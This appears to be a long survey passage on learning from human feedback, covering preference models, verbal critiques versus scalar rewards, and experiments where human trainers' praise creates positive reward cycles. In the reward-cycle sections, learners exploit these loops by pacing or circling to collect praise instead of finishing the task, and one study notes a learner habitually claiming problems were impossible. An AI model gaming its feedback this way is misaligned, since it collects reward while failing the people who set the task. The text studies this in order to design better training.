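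People's choices between two clips that end in different places could show which future they imagine. Suppose one clip ends with the van close to its destination but beside a sheep, and the other ends further away on an empty road. A judge who imagines an expert driver should prefer the first, while one who imagines a clumsy driver may prefer the second. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, allow for such differences by letting a choice depend on the rewards in each clip plus the reward the person expects afterwards. They show that a learner can still infer the person's goals from these choices, even if her beliefs about the future are wrong.

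The most extensive recent human experiments concern a different contrast, between partial return and regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and displays could make people's choices follow one or the other more closely. Choices shifted towards whichever quantity people were shown beside each clip or trained to calculate. Changing the question had a smaller effect. The choices of nine people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" were significantly closer to partial return than those of people asked which path they preferred. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

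One reason may be that people already tend to judge by regret. In an experiment where participants trained on one task and then judged another, those without special training followed regret more closely than people trained to use partial return followed partial return. This supports Knox and colleagues' original finding. But every version of regret in these experiments assumes optimal behaviour after the clip, so the experiments don't test whether people have the current learner in mind.

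Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran an experiment in which tunnels sent the van to a random location, so a good decision might not lead to a good result. Each condition had ten people, and neither of two special questions moved choices significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people would judge a lucky mistake by the decision or the result.

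Other recent work assumes an answer and builds on it. Cho and colleagues label each clip with the policy that produced it, so that a poor outcome caused by a poor policy isn't attributed to chance. This improved learning in simulated robot tasks. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that a person judging half-finished reasoning imagines how it will continue, so optimistic and pessimistic judges may prefer different drafts. Their method improved results on mathematical problems and on datasets of human preferences. They support the psychological claim with earlier research on how people imagine alternatives, and the better training results support it only indirectly.

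Researchers sometimes cite the two human studies as if they agreed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) cites both MacGlashan and Knox for the claim that people rate relative to their expectations. It simulates human ratings with a program that scores each clip by how far the behaviour falls short of an expert's. But people rated the dog's test step differently across the three conditions, whereas a fixed expert standard would have given it the same rating in all of them.

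A better test would combine the two studies. Participants would first watch either a skilled or a clumsy learner, then rate the same set of clips and choose between them. If participants compare the clips with the best behaviour and imagine that behaviour continuing, the learner's history should make no difference. If they compare the clips with the current learner's behaviour, their ratings should change with that history, and so should some choices between clips that end in different places. Describing the learner accurately to some participants and inaccurately to others would also separate the effect of its actual behaviour from the effect of what people expect of it.

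*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) defends the regret model but concedes that the model "does not universally describe human preferences". The baseline people use affects how developers can use stored feedback. If people compare an action with the best behaviour, developers can keep old comparisons and fit new policies to them, as contrastive preference learning does. If people compare it with the learner's current behaviour, praise given early in training may be wrong later. Developers would then have to use the praise immediately, as COACH does, or record how the learner was behaving when it was given.

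## The view that a critique is a message a number cannot carry

Suppose someone asks a language model for a Python function that turns a list of lists into one flat list. The function works but is slow, and she replies, "Good start, but the code can be more efficient." To train the model on this reply in the usual way, a developer first has to replace it with a number, such as 0.6.

The model could learn from the remark that the code is basically sound but too slow, and that the next attempt should do the same job faster. It could learn none of this from a score of 0.6. It might rename the variables, add comments or start again with a different approach, and only later scores would show which change the evaluator wanted. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing her baseline, whereas in words she could say "better than last time".

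*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers throw away much of the feedback they receive when they reduce it to scores. An answer that is correct but repetitive and one that is compact but full of typos may both score 0.8. Some remarks, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because praise is easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a difficult program.

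A developer could keep more of the remark by recording several numbers, such as 1 for correctness and 0.3 for efficiency. But someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and a user may object to something that isn't on the list.

Older learners needed numbers because a word like "efficient" can't directly update a table of action values. A language model has learned from ordinary text what people mean by efficient code, and it can often improve a slow function if the critique stays in the conversation. Without further training, though, the next user who asks for the function may get the slow version again. Researchers have tried several ways to make the improvement last.

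### Training on the remark itself

To train the model on pairs of answers and comments, Luo and colleagues first have it answer each question eight times. They drop the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and keep one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the others. A critic comments on both answers. They then put each comment in front of its question and train the model to produce the answer that received the comment. Poor answers are useful too, because the model learns which comments go with them. After training, a user who wants a good answer puts a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear", in front of a new question. Luo and colleagues call the trained model a feedback-conditional policy.

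If training succeeds perfectly, the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

Suppose the original model writes a slow but correct function 60% of the time, a fast but faulty one 30% of the time, and one that is both fast and correct 10% of the time. The critic gives the comment "correct and efficient" to 80% of the functions that deserve it and 5% of those that don't. Multiplying the probability of each kind of function by its chance of earning the comment gives 0.03, 0.015 and 0.08, which become 24%, 12% and 64% when rescaled to add up to 100%. Asking for an answer that would earn this comment raises the chance of a fast and correct function from 10% to 64%.

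A model trained on comments may be able to produce an answer that earns unqualified praise even if it has rarely seen one. It can learn what each word refers to from comments such as "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong", and can then be asked for an answer that is both "correct" and "fast". Luo and colleagues compare this to the way an image generator can combine familiar captions to draw a banana surfing on the ocean.

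In a second stage, the model answers new questions, each preceded by a favourable comment, and the critic comments on the answers. The model then trains on each answer together with the critic's new comment. If an answer draws criticism despite the favourable comment, the model learns to associate that answer with the criticism.

Luo and colleagues show that this method's ideal policy still maximises a reward minus the usual RLHF penalty, with β set to 1. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer earns the favourable comment. Although training uses many different comments, a model asked for an answer that would earn praise behaves as if praise were its reward.

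In the experiment, the language model GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments and scored each answer. Luo and colleagues used the scores to train a copy of the original model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. On five mathematics benchmarks, the original model averaged 27.0%, GRPO 38.4% and the feedback-conditional policy 38.7%. On three tests of general reasoning, the feedback-conditional policy averaged 47.8% and the best score-based method 47.5%.

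The two forms of feedback came from the same critic, so this near-tie suggests that words added little to accuracy. However, most of these questions have right answers, and a score can capture correctness well. Luo and colleagues chose them because reward-based training works especially well on them. They also describe their method as needing no verifiers or data filtering, but it relied on numbers more than they claim, since they used correctness to select the answers and scores to assemble the favourable comments.

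The comments gave users more control. The model solved 68.5% of the problems in one benchmark when a favourable comment came first, but only 17.1% when the comment was damning. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%. Someone who could only ask for a high or low score could not request code.

### Learning from the revised answer

A user usually wants a good answer at the first attempt, with no critic available. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, therefore use critiques only during training. The learner answers a question, receives a critique of up to 200 words and answers again. When the researchers used a standard algorithm to reward both attempts, the second answers improved but the first ones gained little over ordinary training, because the learner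 had mainly learned to use critiques.

Their first remedy, self distillation, trains the learner to give the revised answer straight away. The learner writes the revision with the critique in view, and training then makes that revision more or less likely as a reply to the original question alone. The size and direction of the change depend on:

reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

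Suppose one of four first attempts is correct, and all four revisions are correct. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with one another, so each would get an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the learner would learn nothing from critiques that worked. Comparing the revisions with the first attempts instead gives each an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This advantage shrinks as the first attempts improve, much as a trainer's praise fades in MacGlashan and colleagues' account of diminishing returns.

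The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique that each of its answers will receive, as well as to answer questions. Predicting criticism doesn't show the learner a better answer, but Song and colleagues argue that it helps because correct answers may be too rare to learn from. A learner that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs on the order of a thousand attempts before it can learn reliably from reward, but it receives a critique after every failure. A learner trained this way can also criticise its own answers when no critic is available, though the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

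A language model with 235 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques, and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training:

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critique and revision | Self distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
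| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (mazes) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (after training on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Song and colleagues also report gains in creative writing, as judged by a language model. They found that critiques could correct a learner's habits when reward alone had not, such as claiming that every problem was impossible.

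One experiment tested whether the content of the critique mattered by replacing it with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both the logic puzzles and mathematics. The learner could still revise its answer, so the improvement in the main experiment did not come merely from trying again.

### A critic that writes

An agent that handles customer service may take many steps before it finds out whether it has succeeded. The critic in an ordinary actor-critic algorithm would guide it with a number after each step. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the critic write text instead.

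Suppose the agent is about to cancel an order without checking who the customer is. The critic briefly summarizes what is likely to follow, such as a cancellation that breaks the company's rules and a failed task, then writes a critique explaining the problem. The agent uses the critique to write a better action, such as asking for the customer's details, and training makes it more likely to take that action right away next time.

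The critic learns to write these summaries much as Q-learning updates its table. After a real step, it combines what happened next with its own prediction of what will follow, giving more emphasis to the nearer event. It then trains to produce this combined summary one step earlier. The critic can therefore link a task's failure to the earlier actions that caused it, even though it trains on single steps. The same language model acts as both agent and critic, with different prompts, so all the critiques come from the model being trained.

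Hong and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns a numerical estimate of value. They also tried a version that used the written critiques only to choose the best of several actions the agent had proposed. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the success rates were:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | Critiques used to choose an action | Critiques used to revise an action |
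|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 31.4% | 32.1% |
| Customer service, retail | 52% | 49% | 51% | 56% |
| Customer service, airline | 41% | 39% | 36% | 43% |
| Hard mathematics | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 72.7% |

Revision did best on all three multi-step tasks, but it had no such advantage in mathematics, where the agent takes only one action and the critic has no later steps to predict.

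In a separate test, Hong and colleagues trained another critic to predict returns as numbers, and had a language model convert each written critique into a probability of success. Somewhat unexpectedly, the numerical critic predicted results better. It explained 41% of the variation in retail results and 28% in airline results, compared with 33% and 26% for the written critiques. Hong and colleagues say they designed the written critic to improve the agent, not to predict returns, and that it leads to a better policy.

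Their results only partly support this reply, because they don't test a policy trained with that numerical critic. PPO uses a different value estimate and differs from their method in other ways too. The last two columns of the table give better evidence. They compare choosing among actions, which requires only a ranking that numbers could provide, with revision, which also uses the explanation. Revision did better on every task, and by 5 to 7 percentage points in customer service. But revision can also produce actions the agent would not have proposed, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the explanation from the value of having more actions to consider.

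### The same labels in words and numbers

A more direct test comes from simulated robots and vehicles. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a learner a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of demonstrations of mixed quality. A program labelled every action in words, using measurements such as the distance to an object and whether the gripper was closed. Each label described how far the task had progressed, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change.

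The learner produces movements, not text, so Yang and colleagues needed a way to train it on words. They first taught a small language model to write the label for any situation and action, then stopped training it. They trained the learner to copy the expert's actions, and added a penalty when its own action made the expert's label less likely than the expert's action did. Suppose the expert moves left and the label is the single word "left". If the language model gives that word a probability of 0.5 after the expert's action and 0.1 after the learner's, the penalty is log(0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.6. The penalty is 0 if the learner's action makes the label at least as likely as the expert's does.

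As controls, Yang and colleagues reduced the same labels to a single number or to categories for progress, quality and movement. They tried each form with an ordinary neural network and with a diffusion policy, which starts with a random action and gradually removes the noise. Averaged over eight tasks, the success rates were:

| Form of the label | Ordinary network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
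| No labels, expert demonstrations only | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| Single number | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Words | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Words did better than a single number in 15 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. All three forms came from the same labels, so this is good evidence that reducing a critique to one number loses something useful.

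The advantage of words over categories is less certain. With the ordinary network, categories worked better than words for parking a car and putting a lid on a box. Much of the difference in the averages comes from one task, hammering a nail, where the success rate was 75.6% with categories and 99.2% with words. Yang and colleagues suggest that words make finer distinctions but also vary in phrasing in ways unrelated to the action.

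They also removed parts of the label in the box task. The ordinary network succeeded 69.6% of the time with only the verdict on whether the action was good. With progress and movement but no verdict, it succeeded 79.6% of the time, almost as often as with the full label. The ordinary network therefore barely needed the verdict, which is the part of the label most like a binary critique. But removing the verdict lowered the diffusion policy's success rate from 69.2% to 62.0%.

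### Wrong and unusable critiques

A detailed critique has more ways to be wrong than a number does. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels in the box task, so that each action got a label meant for another, the ordinary network succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% with no labels. Labels from a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o4-mini, were no better, at 55.2%. They agreed with the program's labels about half the time on progress and quality, but only 19% of the time on how to move.

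Accurate critiques can also be hard to use. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the program's labels in longer and more varied language, the ordinary network's success rate fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. The small language model that had to learn the labels was part of the problem. With a larger language model, the diffusion policy did slightly better with o4-mini's labels than with the program's. When Luo and colleagues included praise for being concise in their favourable comments, the model's answers became shorter and shorter and training became unstable, so they removed such comments.

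Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, argue that a critique's quality should depend on whether it improves the learner's next answer. Their critic is a language model that trains alongside the learner. The learner answers, the critic comments and the learner revises. If the revised answer is correct, both models get a reward of 1. The critic's training also takes into account how the learner will adapt to its comments. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the learner solved 36.6% of problems after GRPO without critiques, 39.6% with a fixed critic, and 46.6% with one trained alongside the learner.

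The last two figures show that a critic's comments have to suit the learner. But this system uses the critic when answering test questions as well as during training, so part of its advantage over GRPO may come from having a second model and a second attempt. To address the difference in size, Singh and colleagues compare models with similar total numbers of parameters. Their system with 2 billion parameters solved 46.6%, while a single model with 3 billion, trained with GRPO, solved 41.4%. The second attempt could still account for some of that difference.

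### What the critic knows

A critic that knows the answer can put it in the critique. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner and was prompted to give concrete hints. The prompt did not include the correct answer, but a model of that size could presumably solve many of the puzzles itself. The learner may therefore have improved because a stronger model was teaching it, and that model could perhaps have taught it equally well by demonstrating solutions. The control in which the feedback was only "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't rule this out, because it withheld the critic's knowledge as well as its wording.

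Joint training raises the same concern. Singh and colleagues reward their critic when the learner's revised answer is correct, whether the critique explained the mistake or simply supplied the solution. The improvement from 39.6% to 46.6% may come partly from the critic getting better at solving the problems.

In a sense, a message is supposed to pass on knowledge, and someone who knows why the code is slow can explain it in a sentence but not in the number 0.6. But to test whether the wording itself helps, an experiment has to keep the critic's knowledge the same and change only the form of the feedback. Luo and colleagues came close to this and found almost no difference on reasoning tasks. Yang and colleagues ran such a test on robot tasks and found that verbal feedback outperformed a single number by 5.9 points with the ordinary network and 4.6 with the diffusion policy. Hong and colleagues'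 result is also hard to attribute to a stronger critic, since the model criticised itself, although its critic learned from the outcomes of real steps.

Models or programs wrote the critiques in all five experiments, so none of them tests how well a learner can use a person's critiques. Luo and colleagues simulated critiques because human feedback is expensive and hard to standardise. When they replaced professional comments with casual ones in the style of an ordinary user, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the original 27.0%. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment together, so the casual ones drew on the same understanding of the answer. A real user may notice that something is wrong without knowing what, or may explain it incorrectly. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering because it can be noisy and subjective. They also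 point to robot studies in which people gave spoken guidance, but these people gave corrections, such as "move a bit to the left", rather than critiques.

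## What happens when people's feedback is added up over time

A designer who turns a person's feedback into numbers must also decide whether the learner should add those numbers up over future steps, as reinforcement learners normally do with reward. If it does, the learner can fail to ever finish the task, even when the trainer never praises a wrong step.

### Pacing in the corridor

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step to the right in the corridor and 0 for every step back. The learner gets no other reward and maximises the discounted sum of her feedback. In B, it can enter the goal for +1 and end the attempt. It can also go back to A for 0, return to B for +1, and repeat this forever. The two choices are worth:

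Finishing from B: 1

Pacing from B: 0 + γ × 1 + γ² × 0 + γ³ × 1 + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

Pacing is worth more than reaching the goal when γ + γ² is greater than 1, which means γ above about 0.618. When γ is 0.9, pacing is worth 4.74, so the learner turns around just before the goal.

The trainer can remove the loop by punishing steps back. If each step back earns −p, pacing is worth (γ − p) / (1 − γ²), which is no better than finishing as long as p is at least γ + γ² − 1. At a gamma of 0.9, p must be at least 0.71. This minimum rises with gamma but never exceeds 1, so in this corridor criticising a step back as strongly as she praises a step forward is always enough. She could instead give a larger reward for entering the goal, but it would have to be at least 4.74 at a gamma of 0.9 and nearly 50 at 0.99.

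A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. If the discount factor, gamma, is 1, the loop is always worth more than finishing because the learner can repeat the gain without limit. If gamma is lower, the learner prefers the loop only when its discounted total is higher than the value of finishing. With a gamma of 0.5, for example, pacing still brings a net gain but is worth only 0.67, which is less than finishing, so the learner enters the goal.

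Ho and colleagues prove that unchanging feedback cannot teach a reward maximiser the target behaviour if the feedback makes a loop of actions worth more than that behaviour. Such a learner by definition settles on whatever is worth most. The proof does not show whether real teachers create such loops, or whether they would change their feedback once they saw the learner repeating one.

### Raising gamma with human trainers

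People tend to praise more than they criticise, which makes positive reward cycles likely. Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or mountain car, and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment and one had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had given mostly praise even though their learners could not clear ten lines a game.

Earlier designers had mostly avoided the problem by choosing low gammas, and the one system with a gamma of 0.99 learned a task that had no end.

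To find out what a higher gamma does, Knox and Stone fitted a fixed reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 mountain car trainers. They then trained a reinforcement learner on each model at 15 values of gamma, giving it 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. All 19 learners finished with the worst possible performance at a gamma of 1, as did 18 of them at 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a gamma of 1 than at 0. When the researchers watched five of the cars, each drove round much the same circuit until time ran out.

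But these people had trained a learner with a gamma of 0, and they might have given different feedback to one that took future reward into account. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment with live trainers. A simulated robot had to cross a 30-state grid world to reach water, and the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers recruited online pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, which the learner received as +1 and −1.

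The learner, VI-TAMER, built a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but used the model as a reward function. It recalculated the value of every state about 40 times per step, so it almost always followed the best policy for its current model. If it failed at the task, the cause was probably the objective rather than slow learning.

Each trainer worked with a gamma of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 until the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as gamma rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal five times at 0.9 and at 1 than at 0, but the difference between 0.7 and 0 was not significant. Each group had only seven to ten trainers after exclusions.

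At each gamma, trainers whose robots never reached the goal had given a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all the others. Some trainers seem to have adapted their feedback to the gamma. Everyone working with a gamma of 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those working with 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot responded only to the punishment key.

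Knox and Stone then searched each finished reward model for loops with a net gain. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83% (they report 86.6% in their summary, which doesn't match the count). Any of these loops would trap a learner with a gamma of 1. Half of the trainers who gave more punishment than reward still created one. The seven trainers who created none all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

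A designer could prevent such loops by making all feedback negative, so that every extra step reduces the learner's total reward, but this works reliably only if every way of ending the task is good. If the robot can also end an attempt by falling into a pit, and the pit is closer than the water, it may head for the pit. Knox and Stone rejected this solution because it prevents the trainer from deciding which endings are desirable.

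### A task that never ends

In the corridor, pacing beats finishing partly because the praise stops at the goal. If entering the goal instead sends the learner back to A, going right earns +1 at every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Pacing earns +1 at every other step, which is worth at most 5.26 at the same γ. Going right is better at any γ above 0.

Generous praise also does less harm in a task that never ends. If the trainer adds a constant c to her feedback on every step, every policy's return rises by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the constant adds more to the return of a policy that takes longer to finish.

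Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change, so a robot that reached the water went back to the start and kept collecting feedback. After exclusions, there were 20 to 23 trainers for each gamma. Performance no longer fell as gamma rose, except at 1. With a gamma of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the goal five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. A gamma of 1 is a poor choice for an endless task anyway, because the returns of different policies can all be infinite.

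The experiment also tested whether a far-sighted learner can work out the goal as well as the route, which is the ambitious argument for summing reward. The researchers placed the successful robots in ten states away from the best route, some of which the robots might never have visited. With a gamma of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the goal from all ten. The researchers then blocked the best route two cells before the goal. Nine of the 19 found a way round within 100 steps, compared with one of 12 at a gamma of 1, one of 14 at 0.9, and none at lower values. Robots trained with a higher gamma may also have seen more of the grid, which would have helped them on the first test.

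This is evidence that summing people's feedback can work under some conditions. The trainers used the same two keys as before and had no special training in setting incentives, yet many of the robots learned more than a set of correct moves, so the feedback must have contained some information about the goal. That information had been hard to use when the task ended at the goal, because the learner would receive no more praise after arriving.

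Making the task endless doesn't guarantee success, though. If a trainer gives +1 for every step in the corridor, in either direction, pacing back and forth earns as much as repeatedly passing through the goal. The trainer still has to give more feedback per step for progress toward the goal than for any loop that avoids it.

The learner must also be able to work out what distant states are worth. VI-TAMER could recalculate the value of all 30 states many times per step, but this is impossible in a large task. Most reinforcement learners mainly update the states near their current position. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that did this and tested it in the endless grid with a gamma of 0.99. This version took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original.

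They think that praise was again part of the cause. The learner's estimates started at 0, so states where it had been praised soon looked better than states it hadn't updated. It therefore tended to stay where it was, and the trainer had no chance to give feedback near the goal. Starting with higher estimates would encourage exploration, but the trainer would have to watch the learner try many things she had already criticised.

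A learner that is worse at maximising feedback can be better at the task. In another experiment, the grid had a pit that was closer to the start than the goal, and reaching either one ended the attempt. With a gamma of 0.99, the version with local updates was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the local version was less likely to find the positive reward cycles in its trainers' feedback. When they made the task endless, VI-TAMER did best.

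Knox and Stone recommend a low gamma for current applications and a high gamma for research on more capable learners, preferably in endless tasks.

### The path-following experiments

The robot's trainers knew what they wanted it to do, but may not have noticed the loops they were creating. Ho and colleagues designed a smaller task to find out what people intend their feedback to do. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. It should move up twice and then right twice, following a path that avoids the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

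In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 isolated moves, which covered every possible move from every tile. A different dog made each move. Participants responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats, coded from −1 to 1. Afterwards they said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and two praises to nothing.

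These answers let the researchers identify positive reward cycles without deciding for themselves how much praise makes up for a scolding. They counted pacing between two path tiles as a positive cycle if the participant had rewarded both moves. For longer loops through the garden, they used the participant's answers about what a dog would prefer. By these criteria, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive reward cycle.

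The researchers had predicted a specific loop, in which the dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. A teacher who rewards correct moves and punishes mistakes would praise the three moves along the path and the move out of the garden, and punish the two downward moves. If praise is +1 and punishment is −1, the loop would earn 4 − 2 = 2. The participants' feedback on it averaged +1.20.

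The loops came from which moves participants rewarded, not from general generosity. Their feedback averaged −0.03 over all the moves, so it was no more positive than negative. This problem is different from the general excess of praise that Knox and Stone found, and subtracting the average from everyone's feedback would hardly have changed it.

Another possible explanation is that participants thought of praise as a message and treats as an incentive, and mixed the two. In a follow-up with 80 people, Ho and colleagues limited half of them to physical rewards and punishments, such as rubs and taps, and the other half to verbal ones. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

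Not everyone was labelling correct moves. When the researchers grouped participants by their whole pattern of feedback, 15 formed a cluster that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house, and punished moves onto garden tiles. The remaining eight fell into smaller clusters. Neither hypothesis had predicted the cluster of 16. Most people in that cluster had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task, so few can have misunderstood it.

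Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route, or expected it to think in terms of types of tile. Either way, their feedback is especially bad for a reward maximiser, since a dog that paces along the path gets a reward for every step. It also causes a problem for an action-signalling learner, which treats praise as marking the one correct action in each state. If the teacher praises both "up" and "down" on the same path tile, that learner learns no preference between them, although it learns to avoid the garden.

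Judging isolated moves may also have made the cycles more likely, because someone teaching a real dog could reduce the rewards as it improved. In the next experiments, participants taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. In one version, 37 people watched it take the correct route for two days in a row and then walk the six-step loop. They still gave the loop an average of +0.67. In a longer version, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop and gave it an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from 0.

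Praise for the correct moves before the last one also fell, by about 0.05 a day in the longer version, but it was still around 0.4 after those seven perfect days. This decline weakens the evidence for a lasting cycle, since the loop no longer reliably earned a net positive reward. The dog never paced back and forth along the path at the end, so the data don't show whether participants had removed every cycle. A teacher who wanted to set incentives could have stopped rewarding these moves much sooner and rewarded only reaching the house.

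### Teaching learners that loop

In the last set of experiments, the learner could respond to the feedback. Ho and colleagues gave each participant one of six learners to teach for ten short days. Four of the six were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. The experiment had three versions, with 180 participants in each. The learner was a dog that sometimes moved at random in one version, a dog that never did in another, and a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet in the third.

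People taught all the learners to stay on the path. They were much more successful at teaching the whole route to action-signalling learners than to reward maximisers, which tended to collect praise on the path instead of entering the house. Participants saw this but did not give the reward maximisers less praise for the intermediate steps. When the dog sometimes moved at random, they even gave slightly more of this praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

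The reward maximisers could learn the route in the time available when a simulated teacher trained them. The teacher gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished moves into the garden or backwards along the path, but did not reward ordinary progress. All six learners, including the two action-signalling ones, eventually learned the route from this feedback. So people's difficulty with the reward maximisers came from their feedback, not from the task or its length.

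In all three versions, participants had less success with reward maximisers that used a map of the grid to plan than with those that learned by trial and error. As with the robot and the pit, being better at maximising feedback made it harder to learn the task.

The results are strong evidence that people don't naturally set incentives for a learner that adds up their feedback. They are weaker evidence that people send messages about a target policy. TAMER ignores later feedback, so positive reward cycles don't trap it either, and a teacher who means "this was a good move" can create the same cycles as one who means "this is the move I have in mind".

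The experiments also leave out everything else the learner might care about, such as a real dog's tiredness. In the corridor, with praise of +1 for steps to the right and a gamma of 0.9, an effort penalty of about 0.42 per step would make finishing at least as good as pacing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that such private penalties and rewards could matter. They also point out that people manage to teach dogs and children even though both are good at maximising rewards, and suggest that both may recognise feedback as communication. The experiments tested only how people teach, so they can't show how dogs and children learn.

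### When adding up does no harm

Some kinds of extra reward cannot create a profitable loop. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, the designer gives each state a number called its potential, written Φ. The learner then receives an extra reward for each step:

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

A learner that goes from A through B to the goal collects this extra reward twice, and the second amount counts for γ times as much:

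[γ × Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ × [γ × Φ(goal) − Φ(B)] = γ² × Φ(goal) − Φ(A)

The potential of B cancels. If the goal has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(A). Intermediate potentials also cancel on longer routes, so every route from A to the goal has the same total. A learner that paces forever also gets −Φ(A), because discounting shrinks the potential of the latest state towards 0. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from A by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

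Ng and colleagues recommended the optimal value, V*, as a particularly good potential. Adding the shaping term to the environmental reward then gives:

reward + γ × V*(new state) − V*(old state)

On average over the possible new states, the first two terms equal the optimal Q of the action. Subtracting V* of the old state leaves Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is the optimal advantage. In the corridor, with a gamma of 0.9, V* is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 at the goal:

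| Step | Environmental reward | Shaping term | Total (optimal advantage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Left in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Right in B | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Left in B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

No step has a positive total, so no loop can produce a gain. Going from B to A and back loses 0.19, while finishing loses nothing.

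*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves more generally that if the highest reward available in every state is exactly 0, always taking an action that earns 0 is optimal for any gamma, because no policy can collect more than 0 in total. A learner can therefore add up optimal advantages without harm, but it gains nothing by doing so, because the best action in each state already has the highest immediate reward.

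A trainer whose feedback followed the optimal advantage would say nothing after a correct step and criticise each mistake in proportion to the expected reward it lost. Few people train this way. Punishment-focused trainers were rare in Loftin and colleagues' studies.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers who train on comparisons may unintentionally learn optimal advantages. The partial-return model adds up the reward at each step, and the regret model is the same except that it adds up the optimal advantage. If people choose by regret, a developer who fits the partial-return model therefore gets an estimate of the optimal advantage but treats it as a reward, and a reinforcement learner then adds it up over future steps.

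This appears to count the person's foresight twice, which does no damage if the estimate is exact, because every later step that the best policy takes adds 0. The mistake even helped in simulations with 100 small grid worlds, where Q-learning learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward because each step's estimated advantage already included information about its consequences. This may explain why the partial-return model often works well in practice although it describes people's choices poorly.

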